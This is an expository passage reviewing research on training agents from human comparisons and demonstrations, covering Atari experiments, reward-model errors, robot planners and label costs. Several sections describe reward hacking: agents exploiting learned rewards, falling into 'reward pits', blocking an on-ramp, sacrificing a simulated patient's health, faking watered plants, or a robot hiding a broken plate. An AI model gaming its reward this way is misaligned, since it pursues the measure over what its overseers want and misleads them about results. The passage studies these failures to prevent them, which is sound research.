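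Private Eye was the only game in which adding comparisons made the agent much worse, and this happened only when the program did not also generate automatic labels. Imitation alone works unusually well in this game, and in Hester and colleagues' runs it slightly outscored training on the true reward. Comparisons probably hurt because points are so rare that most pairs of clips are ties, which leaves the reward model little to learn from. Automatic labels, by contrast, always mark one clip as better. They also improved scores in Hero and Montezuma's Revenge but made no significant difference in most other games.

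Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. In Pong and Enduro, the agents outscored the tester's best recorded episodes, which scored 0 and 803 respectively. Imitation could not have achieved this, but comparisons could, because people can judge a clip without having the skill to produce it. The tester was weak at Pong, though, losing by eight points on average. In five of the other games, the agents remained far below the expert.

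### When demonstrations hurt

In Enduro, agents did worse with demonstrations than without them. They could easily outdrive the tester who recorded the demonstrations, but they kept training on those recordings, which pulled them back towards the tester's driving. This effect also occurs when agents train on the true reward. Hester and colleagues' agent scored about 1,930 in Enduro with demonstrations and 2,200 without, and 11 in Pong with them and 17 without.

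Rohin Shah, writing in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, was surprised that demonstrations took priority over comparisons when the two conflicted, since people are probably more reliable at comparing behaviour than at demonstrating it. Shah suggested detecting such conflicts and following the comparisons. Ibarz and colleagues had tried a simpler remedy, gradually phasing out the imitation loss during training. This raised scores in Enduro but lowered them in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agent still needed the demonstrations.

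Automatic labels can cause the same problem. In Breakout, the highest-scoring strategy is to dig a tunnel through the wall of bricks and let the ball bounce behind it. The recorded expert never did this, so labels that favoured the expert's clips lowered the agent's score.

Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, extended the use of automatic labels. Their method, LEOPARD, ranks demonstrations above everything the agent does throughout training, and can also rank examples of bad behaviour below it. On four simulated tasks, it clearly outperformed the usual sequence of learning a reward from demonstrations and then refining it with comparisons. But the demonstrations came from agents already trained on the true reward, and a program generated the comparisons. The experiments therefore don't show what happens when the agent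 overtakes its demonstrator, as it did in Enduro. LEOPARD would still rank the demonstrations higher, so every new comparison between a demonstration and the agent's behaviour would be labelled incorrectly.

Training on demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards remains a standard approach. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses it mathematically to quantify how much less reward an agent loses while learning from comparisons if it has first trained on demonstrations.

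### How close the agents came to training on the true reward

The last column of the table gives the scores of Hester and colleagues' agent, which learned from the same recordings but received the game's own reward at every step. It scored higher than the agent trained on the learned reward in seven of the nine games, by a factor of about three in Hero and 25 in Seaquest, but lower in Pong and Private Eye.

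Ibarz and colleagues cautioned that this comparison is not fair. Their agents had indirect access to the true reward, because the oracle used it to compare clips. But 6,800 pairs of 25-step clips contain at most 340,000 steps, less than 1% of the agent's experience. A fair comparison, they argued, would let the other agent see the true reward on only 1% of its steps, and they expected that agent to do very poorly. They published no scores for such an agent, so it is hard to tell how large the reward model's advantage would be.

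Hester and colleagues also averaged each agent's score over its best stretch of 3 million steps, while Ibarz and colleagues measured performance at the end of training. This difference makes training on the true reward look somewhat better than it would if both had used the same measure.

The reviewer who asked about extra demonstrations also objected to the oracle, a program that answers according to the game's score. An agent trained on its answers may simply be recovering a reward that already exists, which is weak evidence about tasks that have none. The objection is fair, but the oracle did let the researchers separate causes of failure. An agent trained on the oracle's answers can fail because the reward model doesn't fit them or because the policy doesn't maximise the learned reward. With human answers, it can also fail because the person makes mistakes or wants something other than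 a high score.

### Why the model did not learn the size of rewards

The reward model usually fitted the oracle's answers well. Ibarz and colleagues checked this by comparing its loss with the lowest achievable loss, which is above zero because of ties. The best prediction for a tie is 0.5, which gives a loss of ln 2, or about 0.693. If half of all comparisons are ties, no model can have an average loss below about 0.35.

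In BeamRider, Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the reward model's loss stayed fairly close to the minimum. In Enduro, it was more than four times as high, yet the agent drove well. Points in Enduro depend on the car's speed, so two nearly identical clips can differ by a single point, and the oracle still preferred one of them. The reward model could not predict these trivial preferences, but it learned that crashes are bad. A reward model can therefore be useful for training even when it predicts many comparisons poorly. Rahtz's reproduction had already shown that a model can predict comparisons well and still be useless for training.

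A more lasting difficulty is that a comparison gives the order of two rewards but not the distance between them. Suppose three clips earn 10, 11 and 100 points. The oracle gives the same answer when it compares the 10-point clip with the 11-point clip as when it compares it with the 100-point clip. To learn that 100 points are worth much more than 11, the model needs other comparisons, such as one between a clip with a single large reward and a clip with several small ones. Such comparisons may be rare among random pairs of short clips. Hester and colleagues' agent had an advantage here because it trained on the logarithm of each reward, which compresses large rewards but keeps them larger than small ones.

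In Seaquest, the player commands a submarine, shoots enemies, and earns a large reward for collecting divers and bringing them to the surface. The reward model did not capture how much more the divers were worth than the enemies. As in 2017, a small penalty replaced the end of a game. An agent that never surfaced eventually lost the game, but the extra time spent shooting made up for the penalty. The agent never learned to surface in any of the setups, which kept its scores low.

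*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tried to recover the missing information from other signals. When a preference is strong, people tend to answer faster and judges are more likely to agree. The method ranks comparisons by such a signal and trains the reward model to predict larger differences for stronger preferences. In tests on three simulated robots and a driving task, the signal was the true difference in reward. The reward models generally became more accurate and the policies somewhat better, but many of these changes were within the margin of error. When real people compared texts, agreement between judges was a useful signal and response time was not. It is still unclear whether any easily collected human signal could be used to estimate the size of rewards in video clips.

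### Why human answers did worse than the oracle's

In most games, agents learned about as well from the contractors' comparisons as from the oracle's. They did better with the contractors only in BeamRider, probably because people rewarded promising behaviour as well as points. They did clearly worse with the contractors in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

Part of the reason was that the contractors answered 5 to 10% of comparisons incorrectly. To measure the effect, Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on oracle answers with a fixed share of deliberate mistakes. Errors at the human rate had little effect in most games but considerably hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. Rewards are rare in that game, so few comparisons provide information about them, and a handful of wrong answers may be enough to distort the reward model.

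The rest came from what the contractors were trying to teach. They had no experience of reinforcement learning, and their instructions were to judge only the outcome visible in each clip. They still developed goals of their own:

- In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, though the game takes no points away for dying. The agent became passive, since a character that does nothing risky seldom dies.
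- In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The agent sometimes let the ball drop because the restart offered an easy hit.

Each of these judgments is sensible for a single clip, since a good player avoids dying and hits the ball. They go wrong over a whole game, because the agent adds up the predicted rewards and finds the easiest way to collect them.

The contractors also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. Ibarz and colleagues had expected such guidance to give people an advantage over the oracle in games that are hard to explore, but it created what they called reward pits, where the agent keeps repeating a fruitless behaviour because the reward model gives it a reward each time. For example, if a judge rewards every approach to a ladder, an agent can get more reward by walking back and forth in front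 of it than by climbing. The demonstrations guided exploration more reliably because they showed the whole route.

Online feedback can correct some of these mistakes as they appear, and the agents persistently exploited the reward model only when it was frozen. But new comparisons from the same judge don't help if that judge consistently prefers the wrong behavior.

### Later evidence on wrong answers

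Methods for coping with random errors have improved a great deal since 2018. In *TREND*, Huang, Levy and colleagues (2025) trained three reward models side by side on simulated robot-arm tasks. Each model selects the 60% of comparisons it predicts best for the next model to train on, on the theory that wrong answers are harder to predict. The agent also starts by imitating one to three demonstrations and keeps training on them. With 40% of the oracle's answers reversed, a standard method failed completely at pressing a button. The exchange between models raised the success rate to about 40%, and adding one demonstration raised it to about 90%.

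Huang and colleagues then replaced the oracle with a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text as input. The model gave wrong answers 36% of the time on a drawer-opening task, but their method still succeeded in about 90% of attempts. On two other tasks, the error rate reached 50%, and the method performed poorly.

This kind of filtering works when the right answers are consistent and the wrong ones vary. The contractors who penalized every death in Montezuma's Revenge were consistent, so a reward model could have predicted their answers easily, and there would have been no basis for filtering them out.

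People can disagree with a scripted reward without being mistaken. Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, found that human judgments of drone acrobatics matched a hand-written reward only 60.7% of the time. They attributed the mismatch to the reward, which failed to capture what people value in a manoeuvre. They instead used comparisons to train policies in simulation, which then flew continuous loops on a real drone.

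In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), human answers about a simulated hand manipulating a pen contradict the true reward even more often, in 60% of comparisons in one dataset and 55% in another. Random answers would contradict it only about half the time, so the judges may have been applying a different standard, though the paper treats the contradictions as noise.

A difference between human judgments and a scripted reward doesn't show whether people judged badly or the script describes the goal poorly. In Atari, the goal was to score points, so Ibarz and colleagues could reasonably attribute the difference to errors by the human judges.

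Another option is to train the judges. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), teaching people to judge clips by how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible play led to better learned rewards, but teaching them to add up the reward in each clip gave comparatively poor ones.

### Ideas that did not work

Ibarz and colleagues also listed changes that brought no significant improvement. Several were meant to get more out of a few thousand comparisons. Because the policy and the reward model both have to learn to interpret the same screen, they tried sharing or copying weights between the two, but this made training unstable. Starting the reward model with layers from an existing image classifier helped slightly on a few games. Applying a leading technique for using unlabelled data to the frames nobody had judged barely reduced the number of comparisons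 needed and made training less stable.

The researchers tried giving the reward model the agent's actions as well as the screen, and asking the judge to compare two clips from the demonstrations. Neither helped. They also tried algorithms that learn the whole distribution of future rewards instead of the average, hoping to make the agent less sensitive to the scale of the learned reward, but could not get training to stabilise.

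The researchers covered the score on the screen, as in 2017, but for a time they accidentally covered it slightly differently in the recorded demonstrations than in the agent's own games. A person would hardly have noticed the difference, but the agent's scores fell to zero in the games that relied most on demonstrations. The researchers tried to make the agent more robust by adding noise and stronger regularisation, but this reduced its performance.

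## What happens when the agent exploits the reward model

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained Pong agents using comparisons collected only at the start of training. The agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so they rallied endlessly. This is probably because a beginner at Pong misses most balls and hardly ever wins a point, so the early clips differ mainly in whether the agent missed. A reward model can learn from them that missing is bad, but they contain little evidence that scoring is good. An endless rally is about as good as play can get under such a reward. Christiano and colleagues gave a similar but more general explanation. As the agent improves, it reaches situations that the early clips didn't cover, and a model that has captured only part of the true reward can lead it into bizarre behaviour. They concluded that people have to keep giving feedback while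 the agent learns.

### How training finds a reward model's errors

A reward model can leave something out, as the Pong model did, but it can also overrate some behaviour, and an agent tends to find that behaviour during training. Suppose an agent can choose among a thousand equally good behaviours. The model's predictions are right on average, and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The behaviour with the highest predicted reward is then the one with the largest upward error, about 3.2 points on average. With a million behaviours, that error rises to about 4.9 points. A more thorough search therefore finds larger errors, even though the model hasn't changed.

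A real reward model is also usually accurate near the clips that people compared and less accurate elsewhere, where no human comparisons have corrected its predictions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, treats reward hacking as a form of distribution shift because the comparisons come from one range of behaviour and training moves the agent into another. The agent can exploit the reward model without knowing anything about it, just by repeating whatever earned the most reward.

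Researchers who work on language models call the result reward overoptimization. The true reward typically rises at first, because the model is right about the most obvious improvements, and then falls. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives a formula for this curve. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much the agent's behaviour has come to differ from that of the policy it started from. The true reward is then roughly

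starting reward + a·d − b·d²

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The true reward peaks at d = a/(2b), and at d = a/b the agent is back to where it started. The predicted reward keeps rising the whole way, so it gives no warning of the turn.

### A finished reward model and a new agent

Ibarz and colleagues tested this in their nine Atari games. For each game, they took the reward model from their most successful run with the full schedule of synthetic comparisons, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the agents trained with online feedback in any game, even though it had a finished reward model from the first step. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward rose sharply during training while the game score collapsed.

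Human error can't explain the collapse, because the oracle answered every comparison. Ibarz and colleagues attribute it partly to timing. The predicted reward matched the true reward closely over 1,000 steps but less closely over 25, so the model often gave about the right amount of reward at slightly the wrong moment. This is harmless while the agent plays as it did when the comparisons were made, but a new agent may learn to collect an early reward repeatedly without finishing the task, as in the reward pits described earlier.

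### Whether new comparisons close the loopholes

Ibarz and colleagues concluded that online feedback was effective in preventing reward hacking in Atari games. They argued that once an exploit makes up a noticeable share of the agent's play, it appears in the clips, the judge marks it down, and the reward model stops rewarding it. They compared this to adversarial training, in which a network trains on the inputs that fool it.

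The results are better evidence that online feedback repairs exploits than that it prevents them. Even with new comparisons arriving, the score sometimes dropped for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when some of the oracle's answers were deliberately wrong. The agents had found an error in the reward model and exploited it until new comparisons corrected it.

How soon an exploit appears in the clips being compared depends on the labelling schedule. With human judges, the agent practised for about 1.2 million steps between sessions, or about 22 hours of play. The number of pairs compared per round of 100,000 steps falls from about 50 at the start of training to about five at the end. Suppose an exploit takes up 1% of the agent's play late in training. Five random pairs contain ten clips, so the exploit would appear about once in ten rounds, or once every million steps.

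A delay like this does no harm in a video game, because the agent can start again after a mistake. A robot that drops things or drives off a ledge may not be able to. The repair also fails if the human judge mistakes the exploit for good behaviour.

### Reward models that cannot train a second agent

Online feedback keeps correcting the reward model around the agent's current behaviour. If that agent does well, the model was good enough for it at each stage of training, but it may not be good enough for any other agent. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) studied this by freezing reward models and training new agents on them, as Ibarz and colleagues had done. People who want only a policy can keep the original agent and discard the reward model, but then they can't reuse the goal with a stronger learning algorithm. Allowing that reuse was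 one reason for separating the reward model from the policy.

In McKinney and colleagues' main experiment, a program compared 2,000 pairs of 50-step clips of the simulated Half-Cheetah. They varied how long the original agent practised between batches of comparisons, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total, without changing the number of comparisons. They trained ten reward models per setting and five new agents on each model. More practice made the original agents better and the new agents worse.

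This may happen because an agent that practises a lot between batches soon runs well, so nearly all of its clips show good running. McKinney and colleagues suspected that the reward model is then trained on too few clips of the transition from bad running to good, which is when a new agent needs guidance. If so, this failure differs from the one in Atari, where new agents found behaviour that the reward model overrated. A new Half-Cheetah agent may just be getting poor guidance.

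McKinney and colleagues found that reward models also overrated behaviour in a simpler world, a grid of 20 by 20 cells. A wall with a narrow gap divides the grid in two, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inner half. The original agents seldom left that half, so the comparisons contained little about the outer one. For each learned reward, the researchers calculated a near-optimal policy instead of training one, so a failure of the learning algorithm could not explain poor results. When the reward model was a single network, some of the new policies did much better than the original agent, but almost as many did much worse, earning close to nothing. The network had assigned high rewards to cells it had no data on, and the new policy could head for those cells.

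Averaging five networks removed the problem. In 20 runs, every new policy did at least as well as the original agent, because the networks rarely overrated the same cell to the same degree. The original agents performed about equally well with one network or five, so testing only them would have missed the benefit. However, these were simple tasks with synthetic answers. On a smaller grid, extra practice by the original agent didn't harm the new policies.

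### Repairing a hand-written reward

People can often write a reward that is mostly right, even if an agent would exploit it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from such a reward and use comparisons to correct it. They tested the method on four simulated tasks with known exploits:

- In a traffic task, the written reward is the average speed of the cars. The self-driving cars learn to block a motorway on-ramp so that nobody can merge and slow the traffic down.
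- In a diabetes task, the reward puts too much weight on the cost of treatment, and the agent sacrifices the patient's health to save money.
- In a pandemic task, the reward leaves out the political cost of lockdowns, and the agent keeps strict rules in place when few people are infected.
- In a gardening task, standing on a sprinkler makes dry tomatoes look watered, so the agent never waters them all.

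The method trains an agent on the written reward, and a judge compares its runs with those of a reference policy, such as one that imitates existing practice. A network learns a correction from these comparisons, and the agent trains again on the written reward plus the correction. If the written reward already ranks a pair correctly, a penalty keeps the correction close to zero for both runs. If it ranks the pair wrongly, the penalty applies only to the run the judge preferred, so the easiest way to fix the ranking is to lower the reward of the rejected run. This makes sense because most exploits come from rewards that are too generous. The penalties fade over time in case the written reward was wrong in other ways.

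After two corrections, the repaired rewards produced much better agents than every alternative on three of the tasks. On the traffic task, they only matched the standard method, which learns the whole reward from online comparisons. By the end, the repaired rewards did at least as well as the alternatives on every task.

The standard method often oscillated or got worse as it received more comparisons, because small changes in the reward caused large changes in behaviour. This instability is a problem for the claim that online feedback is enough. Without a true reward to check against, nobody would know when to stop training.

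Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained new agents on the repaired rewards, and this worked reliably. Training for longer than usual did no harm in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but it eventually made the diabetes agent worse, which means the diabetes reward still had an exploitable flaw.

The method requires someone to write a reasonable first reward and supply a reference policy, although a random policy also worked. Judging is the larger burden. Each comparison was between complete runs, which last 5,760 steps in the diabetes task, and a program made the comparisons because expert judges would have been too expensive. All results are averages of only three runs.

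### Planners that search against a learned reward

Some robots use the reward model while they act, comparing several possible plans and choosing the one with the highest predicted reward. This search can exploit the model without any training. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) measured in simulation how much damage this does. Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

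The planner starts from a cloned policy, which imitates recorded behaviour. At every step, it tries 256 random variations on the policy's next 20 actions and adds up the predicted reward for each. It then averages the plans, giving more weight to those with higher predicted reward, and takes the first action of the result. A gentle search weights the plans fairly evenly, while a hard search puts nearly all the weight on the plan with the highest predicted reward. The planner runs the plans in the true simulator, so it has no errors in predicting what its actions will do. Any loss relative to a planner using the true reward therefore comes from the reward model.

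In a drawer-opening task, a robot arm running the cloned policy succeeded in all ten runs. A reward model was then trained on 300 pairs of clips, which one author had compared without knowing their true rewards. With gentle search, the arm opened the drawer in all 20 runs. With hard search, it never opened the drawer and instead pulled at the air about 10 cm short of the handle. When the reward model was trained on 500 synthetic comparisons, hard search left the drawer shut in about half the runs, and the arm sometimes parked in a corner of the workspace that the recorded data had never covered.

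Accuracy on held-out comparisons, the usual check on a reward model, would not have revealed either problem. The model trained on human answers got 97% right, the best result in the study. The model trained on synthetic answers got 88% right, but its predictions had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true rewards of the plans the planner was choosing between. Most held-out comparisons are between clips that differ obviously, while a robot may need to distinguish between plans that are nearly the same.

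The human answers had this weakness. The author could not tell which clip was better in 55 of the 300 pairs, and the planner needed those close comparisons. When Bakshi and Bose trained a model on only the other 245 pairs, with every answer correct, hard search never opened the drawer. When they instead removed 55 pairs at random and ranked the rest correctly, it opened the drawer in six of ten runs.

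Bakshi and Bose also proved how much a search can lose in the worst case. Let σ be the standard deviation of the model's errors across the candidate plans, and let s measure how unevenly the search weights them, from 0 for equal weights to about 16 for choosing the single best of 256. Then

true gain ≥ predicted gain − σ·s

Suppose the predictions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The top plan's prediction is about 2.8 above the average and s is 16, so choosing that plan guarantees a gain only if σ is below 2.8/16, or about 0.18. A gentler search that averages over the best 64 plans reduces the predicted gain to 1.27, but it also reduces s to 1.7, so the guarantee holds for any σ up to 0.73, about four times the previous limit.

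Hard search often gained more on average than this cautious approach, but its worst choices were very bad, and a robot that plans at every step has many chances to make a bad one.

The true return followed roughly the same curve as in language models, a·d − b·d². For the two simulated walking robots, it rose and then fell. On the drawer task with 500 labels, and on a task where the arm slides a plate, it fell from the start. Search became safe on the drawer task with 2,000 labels, but more labels did not help on the plate task. On a window-opening task, search helped at every number of labels, so exploitation is common but not inevitable. The same problem appeared when the reward model scored camera images, as many robot reward models do.

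### Ensembles and limits on search

Bakshi and Bose compared several remedies. The table shows the average true return, where higher is better. The labels for the walking robots came from *Uni-RLHF*'s crowd workers.

| Method | Half-Cheetah | Hopper | Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy, no planning | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
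| Gentle search | 480 | 468 | 707 | 851 | 950 |
| Hard search | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Hard search, cautious ensemble | 295 | 374 | 801 | 261 | 406 |
| Calibrated search | 357 | 539 | 840 | 852 | 959 |
| Hard search, true reward | 980 | 396 | 1,090 | 1,090 | 1,139 |

The cautious ensemble scores each plan by the average prediction of five reward models minus one standard deviation, so a plan can score well only if the models roughly agree. This worked on the drawer task with synthetic labels, where the arm had been wandering into unfamiliar places that the models disagreed about. It hardly helped with human labels. Models trained on the same answers share many of the same mistakes, and their disagreement understated the true error by a factor of up to 2.8. An ensemble also multiplies the compute needed to train and run the reward model.

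Another option is to limit how far the agent can move from known behaviour. Developers of language models usually do this by subtracting from the reward a penalty that grows with the KL divergence from the starting policy. The limit is only useful if the starting policy is worth staying close to. That may be true of a cloned robot policy, but the agents of 2017 began by acting at random and would never have learned a backflip if they had stayed close to that behaviour. Even with a good starting policy, such limits often leave part of the model's potential unused, according to *PIRA* (2025), a paper on reward models for language models.

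Calibrated search sets the search limit by testing the reward model on the planner's own candidate plans. A person ranks 100 pairs of these plans, and the planner searches harder the more often the model's rankings match. If the model does no better than chance, the planner doesn't search at all. When the rankings came from the true reward, the arm succeeded in every run on the drawer and plate tasks. Bakshi and Bose call calibrated search the safest remedy they tested, but on both tasks the robot would have done better without planning. Calibrated search beat the cloned policy only on Hopper.

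Who ranks the plans also matters. The arm opened the drawer in only five of ten runs when the author who had labelled the clips also ranked the plans, because the reward model had learned that author's blind spots. It succeeded in all ten when the other author ranked them.

Collecting labels on the planner's own behaviour helped most. Bakshi and Bose used half of their 500 synthetic labels on recordings of the cloned policy, let the planner act on the resulting reward model, and used the other half on the planner's behaviour. The return on the drawer task rose from 504 to 834 with hard search, and to 975 with the cautious ensemble as well. That is better than the cloned policy and about as good as the result with 2,000 labels collected in advance. This supports the conclusion that Christiano and colleagues drew from Pong, but it has the same drawback that the robot has to act on a flawed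 reward model before anyone can correct it.

### Labels on imagined behaviour

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces ReQueST, a method designed to find exploits before the agent acts. ReQueST first learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action, and then uses it to generate behaviour for the user to judge. Some of this behaviour is what the reward model currently rates highest, which exposes exploits. The rest is what the reward model rates lowest, what an ensemble of reward models disagrees about most, or what differs most from earlier examples. The user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, although the method could also use comparisons.

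In one test, an agent had to reach a goal on a flat map without entering a trap. It trained in the corner near the goal and was then tested from the opposite corner, near the trap. ReQueST's reward model recognised every unsafe position, and the agent never entered the trap. Agents trained on labels of real behaviour had never encountered the trap during training, and 75% of their attempts failed. Reddy and colleagues designed the task to show this advantage, and a program simulated the user.

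*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test with real people. An agent had to collect three apples in a 3D arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours carefully exploring the arena to provide data for the world model. They spent another 10 hours judging imagined clips by drawing a curve of how good each moment was. The first 500 clips showed random actions, and the next 200 showed behavior the reward model rated highest or lowest.

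The agent collected two apples on average. Its training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than an ordinary agent's, depending on the size of the arena, and all of its falls were mistakes the contractors made while exploring. The ordinary agent, trained on the true reward, collected all three apples but fell more than 900 times before it learned to avoid falling.

In a second arena, the ordinary agent received its reward through two blocks, and the reward increased with the distance between them. The agent learned to push the blocks apart and largely ignored the apples. ReQueST was the only method that could do the task.

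Rahtz and colleagues had to correct one flaw in the reward manually. The contractors drew higher reward curves the closer the agent came to an apple, so the best policy would have been to stand beside one forever. The researchers therefore added a large bonus when an apple close to the agent disappeared. They could do this because they foresaw the problem, but foreseeing such problems won't always be possible.

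Most of the human time went into exploring, which could become a serious obstacle in tasks that few people can explore safely, such as flying a helicopter. The method also works best when danger comes gradually. A robot holding a china cup over a stone floor is safe until the moment it lets go, so there is no "almost unsafe" state for a person to penalize.

The world model can also contain errors for the agent to exploit. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reaches the exit of an imagined maze in three steps instead of seven by passing through a wall. A person asked which clip is better might choose the faster one and reinforce the error. The paper proposes asking instead which clip looks more physically realistic.

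Learning a world model entirely from such answers took about a million comparisons, roughly the equivalent of 1,000 recorded steps. Repairing an existing model took far fewer. With 1,600 comparisons aimed at where the model was least certain, its accuracy on a 10-by-10 maze rose from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the comparisons were spread evenly. A program that knew the true rules of the maze gave all the answers.

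## How many comparisons are needed, and what makes the number grow

The first experiments, by Christiano and colleagues, needed little human labour. Contractors took 3 to 5 seconds to answer an average query, so teaching one task took between half an hour and five hours. For an Atari game, 5,000 answers took about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, while renting a machine to train the agent for a day cost about $25. Christiano and colleagues concluded that reducing the number of comparisons further would soon bring little benefit, because computing already cost about as much as the labour.

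A year later, Ibarz and colleagues assumed a rate of 750 labels an hour, or one every 4.8 seconds. Their full schedule of 6,800 comparisons takes about nine hours at that rate and covers less than 1% of the agent's steps.

These prices apply to clips of a second or two that anyone can judge. The total cost rises with the number of comparisons and the time each one takes, and both vary greatly. In later work, the counts range from 50 comparisons for a simulated backflip to the 5.1 million marks that people made in the Playhouse project, which trained agents in a simulated house.

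### Why some tasks need more answers than others

The most obvious reason the number grows is the variety of situations the agent faces. In 2017, 700 comparisons were enough for simulated robots whose reward depended on a few positions and speeds, while Atari agents got 5,500 and still fell short on some games. Simulated robots also need more comparisons when they have to handle objects. One later system used at most 1,400 answers for each walking or running task but up to 50,000 for opening a drawer, where the starting positions and goals changed between attempts. Researchers chose all of these budgets, which may be well above the minimum needed.

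Training also requires new comparisons as the agent improves, because the early ones describe behaviour it no longer shows. The 2017 Atari reward model kept only the latest 3,000 comparisons, so by the end of a run with 5,500 it had dropped nearly half of those collected.

The number of new labels needed doesn't have to grow in proportion to training time, though. In the Atari experiments, the labeling rate falls as training continues, so the number of comparisons collected during training is roughly proportional to ln(1 + T/5), where T is the number of steps in millions. Ibarz and colleagues collected 6,300 this way over 50 million steps. Training for 500 million steps would require about 12,000, less than twice as many. The schedule assumes that a competent player meets few new situations, which is reasonable for Breakout but less so for a robot that keeps moving to new kitchens.

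A third reason is that informative pairs can be rare. Suppose one clip in 100 shows the agent earning a reward and the others show nothing of interest. About 2% of random pairs then contain exactly one rewarding clip, so a person has to judge about 5,000 pairs to get 100 of these. If only one clip in 1,000 shows a reward, it takes about 50,000. The model can also learn from ties, and Christiano and colleagues found them useful as long as they were not too common, but in Private Eye they were too common.

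The remaining reason is the length of the clips. Its effect is less obvious, because a longer clip shows the judge more.

### How much a longer clip tells the model

Suppose clip A is better than clip B by 0.1 units of reward at every step, and the reward model has to learn this difference from people's answers. If both clips last L steps, their totals differ by 0.1 × L, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability p that the judge picks A. Statisticians measure how much one answer reveals about an unknown number by its Fisher information, which here is

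L² × p(1 − p)

The first factor grows because a longer clip magnifies the difference, while the second shrinks because an answer almost certain in advance provides little information. The last column of the table gives the number of answers needed to estimate the difference with a standard error of 0.02.

| Steps per clip | Chance the judge picks A | Information in one answer | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
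| 1 | 52.5% | 0.25 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 73.1% | 20 | 127 |
| 24 | 91.7% | 44 | 57 |
| 50 | 99.3% | 17 | 150 |
| 100 | 99.995% | 0.5 | 5,500 or more |

With 100-step clips, the judge picks B about once in 22,000 comparisons. The model quickly learns that A is better but almost nothing about how much better, because a difference of 0.2 a step would have produced practically the same answers. The size of the difference matters whenever the agent has to trade one good thing against another, as with the divers and enemies in Seaquest.

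An answer is most informative when the two clips' total rewards differ by about 2.4, so that the judge picks the better clip about 92% of the time. The best length is therefore 24 steps if the clips differ by 0.1 a step, and 240 steps if they differ by 0.01. This means clips should get longer as the agent's attempts become more alike. But longer clips also take longer to judge. If judging time grows in proportion to length, clips of about 15 steps give the most information per minute when the difference is 0.1 a step.

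The calculation assumes that its formula is accurate, but people make mistakes even on easy pairs. With Christiano and colleagues' allowance for 10% random answers, the information in an answer about 100-step clips drops from 0.5 to about 0.0004. However, few clips are better than their rivals at every step. Good and bad moments partly cancel, so the totals usually diverge more slowly than in the example, and the loss of information begins at longer clip lengths.

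Long clips also make it harder to work out which steps earned the judge's approval. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik et al., 2026) measured this effect on ten simulated robot-arm tasks with synthetic answers. It kept the total number of steps about the same, for instance by using 10,000 pairs of 64-step clips or 20,000 pairs of 32-step clips. When the agent learned from the model's value for each single step, performance fell sharply as soon as clips were longer than one step, and most of the drop had occurred by about 16 steps. Comparisons constrain only each clip's total value, which probably also spoiled some of Rahtz's runs.

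Single-step clips are no solution, since people can rarely judge them and, as the 2017 tests showed, agents learn much less from each answer.

### When the result takes hours to appear

Some results are visible only at the end of a long run. If the quality of an agent's work depends on everything it did over eight hours, a person who watches both runs of a pair in real time needs 16 hours to make one comparison. At that rate, the 6,800 comparisons that took nine hours in Atari would take 108,800 hours, or about 54 years of full-time work, and cost nearly $800,000 at the minimum wage that Christiano and colleagues used.

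This is 12,000 times the Atari figure for the same number of comparisons. Playing the recordings at ten times normal speed would still leave about 10,900 hours. The time falls much further if the result is visible at a glance, since comparing two photographs of a cleaned room takes seconds. But a photograph doesn't show whether the robot broke a plate and hid the pieces. Cutting the number of comparisons tenfold would save only as much time as the faster playback, so label-saving methods alone cannot make such tasks practical.

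### PEBBLE: better first questions and reused experience

Those methods can still make a large difference when clips are short. The best-known example is *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), a system from UC Berkeley built around two changes to the 2017 training loop.

The first change replaces the random behaviour that people judged at the start of the 2017 runs. PEBBLE lets the agent explore for 10,000 steps before anyone answers a question. During this time its only reward is for novelty:

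reward for state s = log(distance from s to its k-th nearest neighbour)

The neighbours are the states the agent has already visited. A robot that lies on the floor twitching stays close to those states and receives little reward, while one that rolls over or gets up receives more. By the time a judge sees the first pair, the clips show a range of movements. This serves the same purpose as the demonstrations in Ibarz and colleagues' experiments, but doesn't require anyone who can do the task.

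The second change lets the agent reuse its experience. The algorithms used in 2017 coped with changing rewards partly by discarding experience soon after using it, before its rewards went out of date. PEBBLE stores everything the agent has done and recomputes all the stored rewards whenever the reward model changes, so the agent can learn from the same experience many times and reach good behaviour in fewer steps. Ibarz and colleagues' Atari agent had already recomputed rewards in a similar way, but they had not studied how much this contributed. Recomputing rewards does not update old human answers, which still describe the old behaviour.

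Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE on three locomotion tasks and six tasks for a simulated robot arm:

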